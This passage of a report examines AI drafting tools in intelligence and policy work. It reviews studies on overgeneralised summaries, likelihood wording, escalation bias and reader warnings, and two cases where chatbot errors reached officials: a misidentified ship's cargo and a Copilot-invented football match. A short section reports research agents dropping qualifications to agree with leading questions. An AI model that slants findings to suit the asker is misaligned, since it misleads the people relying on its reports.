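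Depending on the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusion in 69 to 73 per cent of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 45 to 60 per cent and DeepSeek in 26 to 67 per cent. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, but all ten models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for a journal. They report that the models were "nearly five times more likely" to generalise broadly. This figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, so the difference in frequency is smaller than the wording suggests. If 20 of every 100 human summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 55 of every 100 machine summaries would.

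The test is strict, because it counts any change of tense, whether or not the broader statement was justified. After testing a few metals, a physicist may reasonably write that metals expand when heated. A policy reader has less reason to accept such a generalization, since a measure that worked in one country or year often fails in another.

When asked simply to summarise medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o broadened 45 per cent of conclusions. Telling it to avoid inaccuracies raised this to 60 per cent. Singha Roy and colleagues got better results from instructions, perhaps because their instructions named the faults to avoid, but they also used newer models. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is, helped more. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at zero than at 0.7. Many chat services do not let users change this setting.

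### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. An office that uses likelihood words can compare its record with the official American probability ranges for those words. The record below is invented.

| Word in the drafts | Official range | Forecasts | Came true | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 50 | 32 | 64% | Overconfident |
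| Likely | 55–80% | 60 | 40 | 67% | Calibrated |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 40 | 12 | 30% | Calibrated |

In this office, events rated "very likely" happened slightly less often than those rated "likely", so the stronger term misled readers. No single forecast could have revealed this, because some "very likely" events don't happen even when the forecasts are well calibrated.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If two thirds of the events in some field happen, a drafter who calls every one of them "likely" is perfectly calibrated but gives readers no help in deciding which ones to prepare for. Forecasts also need to rate the events that happen as more likely than those that do not. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, which for confidence in answers is the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than random guessing.

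Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, applied this measure to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models answered questions in mathematics, science and medicine and described their uncertainty in words, which the researchers converted into numbers using the values people had given 115 such expressions in earlier studies. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the words separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where its words did worse than chance.

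Duan and colleagues then replaced the human values with numbers calculated from how often the model was right when it used each word. The new numbers predicted errors much better. A model's "likely" therefore contains some information, but on the model's own scale. An office could build such a scale for its own drafting software, but it would have to wait for the outcomes of its forecasts, whereas the researchers had exam questions with known answers. It would also have to rebuild the scale whenever it changed models.

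A draft that claims 95 per cent confidence may sound more precise than one that says "very likely" but have no better basis. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises earlier work in which models that had to state their confidence as a number gave almost the maximum every time, whether they were right or wrong.

### What models mean by "unlikely"

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions of probability and compared the answers with average human values from 20 older studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and matched the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher values than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

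The values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, so the models placed each word about five points higher on average. If a model takes "unlikely" to mean 25 per cent and its reader takes it to mean 20, the reader will underestimate the risk. The abstract reports a systematic upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely", but the results support this less firmly. The extra inflation for negative words averaged only two points, and the researchers call it "suggestive rather than established".

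A five-point difference is small compared with the official range for "unlikely", which is 25 points wide. Writers and readers who both use the official table can ignore it. The experiment did not test whether models follow that table, and it presented each word alone rather than in a forecast.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people gave the same word, such as "unlikely", a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. A minister may therefore take "an attack is unlikely" to mean a higher probability than "a delay is unlikely", even if the writer meant 30 per cent both times. Printing the probability range beside the word would reduce the misunderstanding.

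In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for the likelihood word that fitted it best, and then separately asked what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was within 15. Four small models were off by more than 25 points on average, which is worse than a program that always answers 50. An office that uses a small model to check the likelihood words in drafts could be adding errors.

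*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) proposes tying a model's expressions of uncertainty to a measurement. Software estimates the model's confidence in each statement from how far it agrees with other answers the model gives to the same question. The model then learns to use the phrase that people associate with that level of confidence. This is the wrong basis for intelligence analysis, because agreement between answers measures the model's consistency and not the quality of its sources. If a model repeated a planted story in every answer, this method would teach it to describe the story as almost certain.

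### Separating facts from judgements

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the American standards, those on separating information from judgement and on assessing alternatives. McMahon, an American intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, chose these two because they can be tested simply. The report sets out criteria for an experiment but contains no results.

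One example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" replaces three facts with an interpretation. It should list the facts, then suggest separately that they may indicate counter-surveillance, citing a source that describes such behaviour. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

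An alternative explanation has to meet the same criteria. It must be plausible and state its assumptions, and the draft must explain which weakness in the evidence or reasoning makes it less persuasive than the main judgement. In McMahon's example, the driver might have been lost. Adding "other explanations are possible" is not enough, because it doesn't give the reader a specific alternative to assess.

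McMahon suggests prompting the tool to distinguish between the information in its library, its assumptions and its judgements. A model could still list "drove evasively" as information, so a reviewer has to compare each item with the surveillance report.

A later test, CyberThreat-Eval, partly overlaps with the earlier one. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a survey published in July 2026, describes how models worked through three stages of a real analyst's job. They selected relevant items from 488 articles, followed leads across 55 web addresses and drafted a report that named the likely attacker and stated a level of confidence. The models selected articles adequately but did worse at each later stage, and none attributed complex attacks well enough to satisfy analysts. One organisation produced the test and did not fully publish its criteria.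 The test included models of the GPT-4 generation, which are now old, and examined models working alone rather than research agents.

Older experiments suggest why models may have difficulty generating alternatives. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024), models summarised groups of documents well but did not propose sound speculative connections, even after repeated changes to the prompt. One attempt linked two people because they had similar names. An earlier trial by Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) found ChatGPT useful for some intelligence tasks and very wrong on others. Current models may do better, but a US Air Force unit still lists compliance with ICD 203 as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

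In her article for the CIA, Pfaff warns that generative AI may drive analysts towards the most common interpretation, although their standards value dissent and methods such as devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. Her prediction would follow from how models work, because they generate typical text and the typical explanation of an event is the one that most authors have already given.

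### Slant in foreign policy recommendations

Policy papers also recommend actions, and models differ in what they recommend. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Most scenarios used the placeholders "Actor A" and "Actor B", which the researchers replaced with the names of different countries to produce 66,473 questions. For each question, the model chose between two or three responses. In a three-way question on escalation, the middle option was a threat, a show of force or a cyber operation.

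Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models also treated countries differently, often recommending less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom.

Because the scenario stayed the same, the country names must have caused the difference. But a country's name also conveys information about its army, allies and past conduct, which may be good reasons for different advice. Jensen and colleagues say the benchmark has no correct answers, so the results show that the choice of model can change the recommendation, but not which model gives better advice.

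Choosing from a short menu also differs from drafting a paper, in which a model can add conditions or decline to recommend anything. The benchmark did not test forecasting, which an intelligence assessment needs. A model that advises China to show restraint may not predict that China will do so. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so an office would have to test its current model. It could do this easily by swapping the country names in its own prompt and comparing the drafts.

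Wargame studies also suggest that models tend to escalate, though the results are inconsistent. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which all five models were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests that models may have learned this from scholarship on international relations, which focuses more on how countries escalate than on how they de-escalate. Nobody had tested that explanation when the paper appeared. Jensen and colleagues also cite wargame research in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation, and a study in which prompts with similar meanings produced inconsistent advice.

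### Agreement with the question

A question can imply a conclusion. In the reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, smoothing was more pronounced when the user asked which of two approaches appeared more promising and why. That question presupposes a winner, and the agent dropped qualifications that made its choice harder to defend. Requests for an overview had a similar effect, because the agent generalised from one result to the whole topic. The researchers noticed these patterns while reading and did not publish separate rates for them. They also cite *DeepTRACE*, a study in which research agents gave one-sided answers to questions on debated topics.

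The sources can change with the wording of the question, as Maristany de las Casas found when questions demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The language of the prompt also affected the results of Lin and Blachez's test of pro-China falsehoods.

An official who asks "Why is Norland preparing an invasion?" may therefore get a well-cited argument that an invasion is coming, including sources that the machine would not have found with a neutral question. The draft then seems to confirm what the official already believed. People also seek out agreeable evidence without machines, and this confirmation bias contributed to a flawed assessment by West Midlands Police. The official could instead ask, "What could explain twelve landing craft at Port Amsel, and what evidence would count against each explanation?" This wording leaves the answer open and prompts the machine to give the alternatives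 that the standards require.

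## Two security cases in which a machine error reached decision-makers

In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. In October 2025, police in Birmingham, England, defended a ban on visiting football supporters in a document that mentioned a match that never took place. In both cases, an AI tool answered a query incorrectly, and several officials passed the answer on.

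The evidence is much stronger for the Birmingham ban than for the ship case. Inspectors looking into the ban watched recordings of the meetings, read about 200 documents and held 20 interviews. Everything public about the ship comes from one news organisation's unnamed sources.

### The report about the Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's story. The table uses that summary to trace the error from the first query, and adds a check at each step that could have caught it.

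| Step | What CNN's sources described | A check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Query | An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, the list of goods on board, into a chatbot | Read the manifest and ask a specialist what the listed goods are for |
| Combination | The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo | Write down which source supports each part of the identification |
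| Formatting | The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report | Separate what the sources reported from what the chatbot concluded |
| Circulation | The analyst sent the report out | Have a second analyst compare it with the manifest before release |
| Preparation | Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off | Ask for the underlying evidence before ordering an operation |
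| Discovery | Officials examined the report more closely and found the error | This check worked |

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented an item, attached one from another document to this ship, or mistaken an ordinary industrial material for a weapons component. Reading the ship's manifest would expose the first two mistakes but probably not the third, which needs a reader who knows what a nuclear programme buys. It is also possible that the chatbot gave a defensible answer listing a weapons use among several, and the analyst introduced the error by dropping the others.

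Mixing open and classified material makes such an error harder to find. If the intercepts established only the ship's route and the claim about its cargo came from a web page, a reader who saw classified signals intelligence among the sources could easily assume that it supported the cargo claim. The American directives on analysis require authors to describe their sources, partly to prevent this mistake, but an analyst can do so only if the chatbot shows which source each statement came from.

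It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is not known whether the tool was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform. If the tool searched government databases itself, it was presumably running on a government network, but the analyst could also have pasted the material in. The answer may matter little for accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

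The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating reports in the standard format as reliable. An analyst who fills in that format by hand has to decide how to describe each source and how confident to be, but an analyst who uses a model can skip those decisions.

Four people told CNN how far the preparations had gone, and one called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The first claim is hard to assess without knowing what the ship was carrying, and the second is an opinion about how China would have reacted to a boarding that never took place. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the ship originated, responded to CNN's requests for comment. Ynet and The New Republic both retell CNN's story, so they do not corroborate it.

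### The senators' letter

Within two days, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The three are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending panel, respectively. They asked for immediate investigations by the relevant inspectors general, who audit government departments from within. According to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, the senators wanted the inspectors to have unrestricted access to the evidence on the ship, a strike in Iran and any similar case not yet public.

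The senators' letter adds no independent evidence about the ship. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes the letter's reference to "a public report" on an operation driven by a "potential AI-hallucination". That wording is more cautious than the account from CNN's source. Gulf News also points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

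The strike in Iran hit a school in Minab in February and killed nearly 200 children and adults, according to Report. The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. CNN had earlier reported that American commanders ignored a warning about the data's age. If both accounts are right, the cause differs from that of the ship report, because a system can process an old map correctly and still select a school as a target. Staff would prevent that by updating the data and heeding warnings, not by checking the machine's text for invented details.

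The senators blamed both cases on agencies that had put rapid adoption ahead of governance, and criticised the revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security. They also wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". That demand is reasonable for facts an analyst can look up, such as a ship's cargo, but applying it to forecasts would conflict with the existing American standard, which tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

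By early October, no inspector general appeared to have published a finding, and neither Hegseth nor Clayton appeared to have replied in public.

### How the Birmingham ban came about

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel on 6 November 2025. Police in Britain advise on such events through a safety advisory group, a local body that recommends conditions for the council's safety certificate. West Midlands Police at first planned to admit the visiting supporters, but decided against it after studying the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

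Three levels of officer prepared for the match. A gold commander sets the strategy for an event, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each run one part of the plan, such as intelligence.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | An officer discusses the Amsterdam match with Dutch police by video |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group orally |
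| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with several inaccurate statements |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises that no Maccabi supporters should attend |
| 24 October | The police give the group a written report that mentions the invented match |
| 6 November | The match takes place without Maccabi supporters |

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, ordered an inspection. Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, gave her the first findings in a letter dated 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). He listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October.

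| Statement in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling supporters had links to the Israeli army | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
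| 500–600 supporters apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Supporters targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one flag that supporters had pulled down, and official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver |
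| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

One interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called the match "an AI hallucination".

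### How much the invented match mattered

The sentence about West Ham contains no accusation. If the match had taken place without trouble, it would have been a reason to admit the supporters. The other seven statements make the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or the supporters look more dangerous, and the one about the river presents a victim as a culprit.

The invented match also could not have caused the original decision, because the group had advised the ban eight days before the error appeared, after oral briefings that Cooke considered largely accurate. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police, wrote that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". This can be true only of the second decision. The group's chair had promised a "wholly fresh consideration" on 24 October, and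 the ban remained in place afterwards.

Copilot may have contributed more than the false match, however. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by a cross-party committee of MPs, refers to confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. According to the committee, the letter of 10 October contained some of this material, and the group's chair received the letter six days before the group advised the ban. Cooke found that the oral briefing of 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but thought the commanders must have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

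The committee did not identify which claims Copilot had supplied. The force recorded at least one suspect figure in the October letter, that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 officers, as coming from the Dutch police, so it may not have come from Copilot. The later figure of 5,000 may also have come from people. The Dutch commanders recalled telling the force that 5,000 officers had been on duty for an Israeli match in Paris, while the chief constable, Craig Guildford, called the figure a "professional assumption".

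The force already had the information it needed to correct the story about the river. Cooke notes that official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed during its planning, identify the person in the canal as a Maccabi supporter. A support check would have caught the error whether a person or a machine had made it.

The police's omission of intelligence probably distorted the assessment more than the invented match did. In early September they had received high-confidence intelligence of calls in some local communities to "arm themselves" before the Maccabi match. The committee found that the force's evidence to the group nevertheless focused heavily on the danger from Maccabi's supporters. Birmingham's council leader, John Cotton, told MPs that the police had not shared the intelligence, according to The New York Sun's *UK Police Chief Resigns After Inquiry Shows Intelligence Behind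 Israeli Fan Ban*. Under the American analytic standards, this would be a failure to acknowledge significant contrary information. Checking every sentence in the report against its source would not have revealed the omission, because the report did not mention the intelligence.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the police presented it. The police had consulted only the Dutch police, and apparently not those in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. He found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent, and attributed the unbalanced public statements to carelessness.

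### Where the police could have caught it

The researcher who ran the Copilot search could have caught the error most easily, by spending a minute or two checking a list of either club's past matches. The IOPC is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

The force also had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but some of the material in the report never went through it. The silver commander wrote the report without the involvement of the bronze commander for intelligence, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Either the silver commander or those who approved the report could have asked for a source for each of the eight statements.

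The force asked the UK Football Policing Unit to review its intelligence and decision-making. That outside review is dated 21 October, two days before the report with the invented match, so it could not cover anything added to the assessment afterwards.

The advisory group's chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The committee still criticised the group for challenging the police too little, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The group asked for a clearer rationale on 9 October and received the inaccurate letter of 10 October in reply. After the ban drew public criticism, the group made another request and received the report of 24 October, which contained much more material and more errors. The committee thought that these requests had let the police "further harden their evidence". An office asked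 only for more justification can respond by collecting more claims that support its conclusion. The police would have found that harder to do if the group had asked for the sources behind their existing claims.

Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, did not raise the alarm even though he had a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicts the police account. He told MPs on 1 December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though he was still making inquiries. In the same session he quoted at length from the Dutch report.

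### The chief constable's changing evidence

Guildford gave MPs three explanations for the invented match.

| Date | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | It came from "social media scraping", not from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | It came from a Google search, and the force does not use AI |
| 12 January 2026 | It came from Microsoft Copilot |

In his apology, quoted by The New York Sun, Guildford said others had told him the match came from a Google search. The committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee found "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in the chief constable, who had faced a direct question about AI five weeks before. It had also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

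The false explanation spread much as the false match had. Someone said where the statement had come from, and a senior officer repeated that account to Parliament without seeing any proof. Asking for the source would have exposed both earlier explanations, because if the match had come from social media or a Google search, somebody should have been able to produce the post or page. An AI assistant can give an answer that isn't based on any such post or page.

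Mahmood announced on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired two days later (The Independent, *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*). The IOPC opened its investigation on 19 January. Its director general, Rachel Watson, said it would examine how the force had obtained its information and "what checks were in place" (The Independent, *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*).

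On 26 August the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and the staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two more officers for possible misconduct. The allegation against the senior officer concerns the accuracy and impartiality of the briefing, regardless of whether a person or a machine supplied its contents. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

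The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September, under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes the report's new detail on the use of AI, but the article's facts about the match and Copilot were already in Cooke's letter. Most of the report concerns public safety at events in general. It calls for a government review and makes 36 further recommendations, a few of them on AI.

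### How an error gains authority as it is passed on

A chatbot's answer has little authority on an analyst's screen, because the analyst knows where it came from and can ask again or look elsewhere. Once the answer is in a report, readers see it under a command's name and in a familiar layout. Each person who forwards the report appears to endorse it, even if they have checked nothing.

Suppose four people review a report in turn, and each would find a particular error half the time if they checked for it. If all four check independently, the error survives about 6 per cent of the time (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). If the last three skip the check because they assume the first has done it, the error survives half the time. The decision-maker sees four approvals in both cases. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, suggest that even the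 first check may be less thorough than it appears.

An official format used to be some evidence of care, because producing it took time and an analyst had to handle the material. In the ship case, AI supplied the format as well as the claim, so the layout was no evidence that anyone had thought about the cargo. In the police case, however, the public evidence suggests that an officer wrote the report, and its authority came from his rank and his superiors' approval. The force also sent unusually many senior officers to the meetings. Cooke thought they argued so emphatically that the group had "little or no option" but to accept that a ban was the only way to protect the public.

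The recipients in both cases could not see how the text had been made. American officials learned about the chatbot only when they examined the report just before the operation. In Birmingham, the advisory group could not have known about Copilot, since the chief constable himself did not know. If a note beside the West Ham sentence had named Copilot as its source, the silver commander would at least have known that he had no fixture list or news report to support it.

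The error can also spread beyond the document. One officer told Cooke that the force had based its main media messages on the silver commander's report. An interview with an officer could therefore look like independent confirmation of the report.

People are less likely to question a false claim if it fits what they already fear. A report of nuclear components on a ship in the Middle East would have been alarming at any time, and during a war with Iran it must have seemed urgent. This is inferred from the circumstances, since nothing public shows what the analyst or the officers expected to find. For the police, Cooke's finding of confirmation bias is direct evidence. It applies better to the claims about Amsterdam than to the West Ham match, which supported no particular view of the supporters. The match probably went unquestioned because it looked like a routine background fact.

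### How far AI explains each case

If CNN's account is right, the chatbot caused the error about the ship. Without its misidentification, the analyst might have read the manifest correctly or found it unclear. Human analysts can also misidentify cargo, and American intelligence made serious mistakes about Iraq's weapons in 2002 without any language model. AI seems to have added speed and polish, because one person could turn a manifest into a finished report without needing a colleague who might have asked a question.

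The report reached commanders, and they acted on it, because of ordinary failures of checking. Somebody allowed an analyst to circulate a claim about nuclear weapons components, and commanders began preparing to board a ship before anyone had examined the evidence closely. These failures would have been just as dangerous if the mistake had come from a human source instead of AI.

In Birmingham, the use of AI explains the invented match and an unknown share of the claims about Amsterdam. It does not explain the missing intelligence about threats to the visitors, or why the officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Critics could see that the evidence was poor without knowing about Copilot. More than a month before the force admitted using it, John Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that some of the intelligence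 was "not intelligence at all" (Ghermezian, 2025, *UK Gov’t Adviser*).

Without the West Ham sentence, the ban would almost certainly have stood, because the group had already advised it and the other claims all supported it. What would have happened without any use of Copilot is less clear. The committee described the force's view of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point" for the ban. Copilot may have shaped that view, or it may only have supplied details for a conclusion the commanders had already reached. The second explanation seems more likely, since the force changed its position after meeting the Dutch police and reading official Dutch reports. The dates and wording of the Copilot queries could settle the question, but neither the committee nor the inspectors have published them.

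## What warnings and AI labels do to readers

The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship and the advisory group in Birmingham did not know that a chatbot had supplied some of their information. They could have learned this from a notice on the document, which would have taken almost no effort to add. Readers of machine-drafted analysis may see four kinds of notice.

| Notice | Example in a report on Norland's navy | Information it gives |
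|---|---|---|
| Accuracy warning | "This report may contain errors." | Some statement somewhere could be false |
| AI label | "A language model drafted this report." | How the text came about |
| Uncertainty mark | "Forty landing craft (one source, unconfirmed)" | Which claim is doubtful |
| Review statement | "An analyst reviewed this report before release." | What a person did to the text |

Experiments on these notices also measure different outcomes. Trust is a reader's willingness to depend on the author or the tool, and belief is how far the reader accepts each statement. Discernment is the ability to tell true statements from false ones. Checking means opening a source to find out whether a statement is true. Suppose a draft correctly dates a Norland exercise to May but wrongly gives the navy forty landing craft. A discerning reader accepts the date and rejects the number. If a notice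 makes readers doubt both statements equally, belief falls but discernment does not improve. A reader can also distrust a draft without opening any of its sources.

### General accuracy warnings

In one experiment, a general warning slightly improved people's ability to tell correct answers from false ones. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 American adults 18 answers that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written to general questions. Six answers were correct, and the researchers had told the model to add small inventions to six others and large ones to the remaining six. With every answer, about half of the participants saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), and a false answer counted as detected if they gave it a 1 or a 2.

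| Type of answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning | Detected without warning | Detected with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Small invention | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Large invention | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered belief in the false answers and left belief in the correct ones almost unchanged. That is better than general suspicion, which would have lowered both. But even with the warning, participants detected less than 40 per cent of the small inventions, the share that someone choosing ratings at random would have detected. The errors that reviewers find hardest to spot in a policy paper, such as a wrong month in an otherwise accurate sentence, resemble the small inventions more than the large ones.

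The warning did not reduce how often participants liked or shared false answers. The experiment did not record whether anyone looked up a fact. Two thirds of the answers were false, a far higher share than a reader would expect in an official report. The typical participant finished in about 16 minutes, but an analyst who sees the same warning under every answer for a year may stop noticing it.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, examined how people use a model's advice when it comes with a warning. Their 400 American participants answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had selected so that much of it was wrong, and could change their answers. In one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information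 and adapt it to the problem.

Bo and colleagues counted only the cases in which the advice differed from a participant's first answer. They compared how often people followed advice that would improve their answer with how often they followed advice that would not:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The table gives the results for the LSAT questions.

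| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |

More than half the time, participants who saw no warning gave up their own answer for advice that was no better. They had just worked through the question themselves and could earn a bonus for a correct answer, so this is a clear example of automation bias. An official who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question has even less to compare its answer with.

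The warning seems to have helped on the LSAT questions, but the evidence is thin. The improvement in the ratio was the only statistically significant result among 12 such comparisons in the study, so it may be due to chance. The warning did not significantly improve the share of correct final answers or the ratio on the jars. Bo and colleagues expect any benefit to fade with long use, as people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded.

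A warning could even make a text seem more trustworthy. In Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026), 52 people gave 378 ratings of short advisory texts on finance, medicine and AI. The texts had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5. In written comments, some respondents took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

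This reaction is plausible, because people often trust an adviser more for admitting a weakness. But Todkar did not publish trust ratings with and without a disclaimer, so the survey cannot support the claim in its subtitle that disclaimers "create overconfidence". Respondents also may not have thought that an AI had written the texts in the AI category, because those texts were about AI systems and their disclaimer described them as general information on that subject.

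The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much respondents said it influenced them. They rated its influence at 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold at the end and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People who report being influenced by a notice they never saw are probably guessing, so these ratings are a poor measure of whether anyone read the disclaimer. The sample was also small, mostly male and highly educated.

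### Whether doubt leads to checking

For a warning to work, the reader has to doubt the claim, check it and act on the result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) reviewed research on these steps. Organisation-backed advisers are AI systems that people reasonably take to speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's internal knowledge tool. The review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered.

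All 18 studies in the review's main table examined whether people relied on the AI, six examined whether they verified its answers, and only two examined whether they were sceptical. Most of the research therefore cannot show where a warning failed. Readers who still accept a false claim may never have doubted it, may have doubted it without checking, or may have checked it badly, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

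Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025), a message discrediting AI as a source reduced people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims from an AI on their reasoning. This is good evidence that people's awareness can change without their behaviour changing.

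In their review, Blanchard and colleagues also cite the experiment by Bo and colleagues as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more easily than behaviour. But Bo and colleagues did not measure awareness, and the warning in their LSAT task did appear to change behaviour. The review's conclusion therefore depends more on Spearing's experiment than Blanchard and colleagues suggest.

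A general warning applies equally to every sentence, so a reader who takes it seriously has to check them all, which can take a whole working day for one long report. Most readers will check nothing or pick a few claims by instinct.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. An office could write a similar notice from its own records, such as "This tool often gets dates wrong and leaves out a study's limits. Compare both with the cited page." The office would have to update the notice whenever it changed models, because the models in the benchmarks make different mistakes.

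### AI labels and trust in the author

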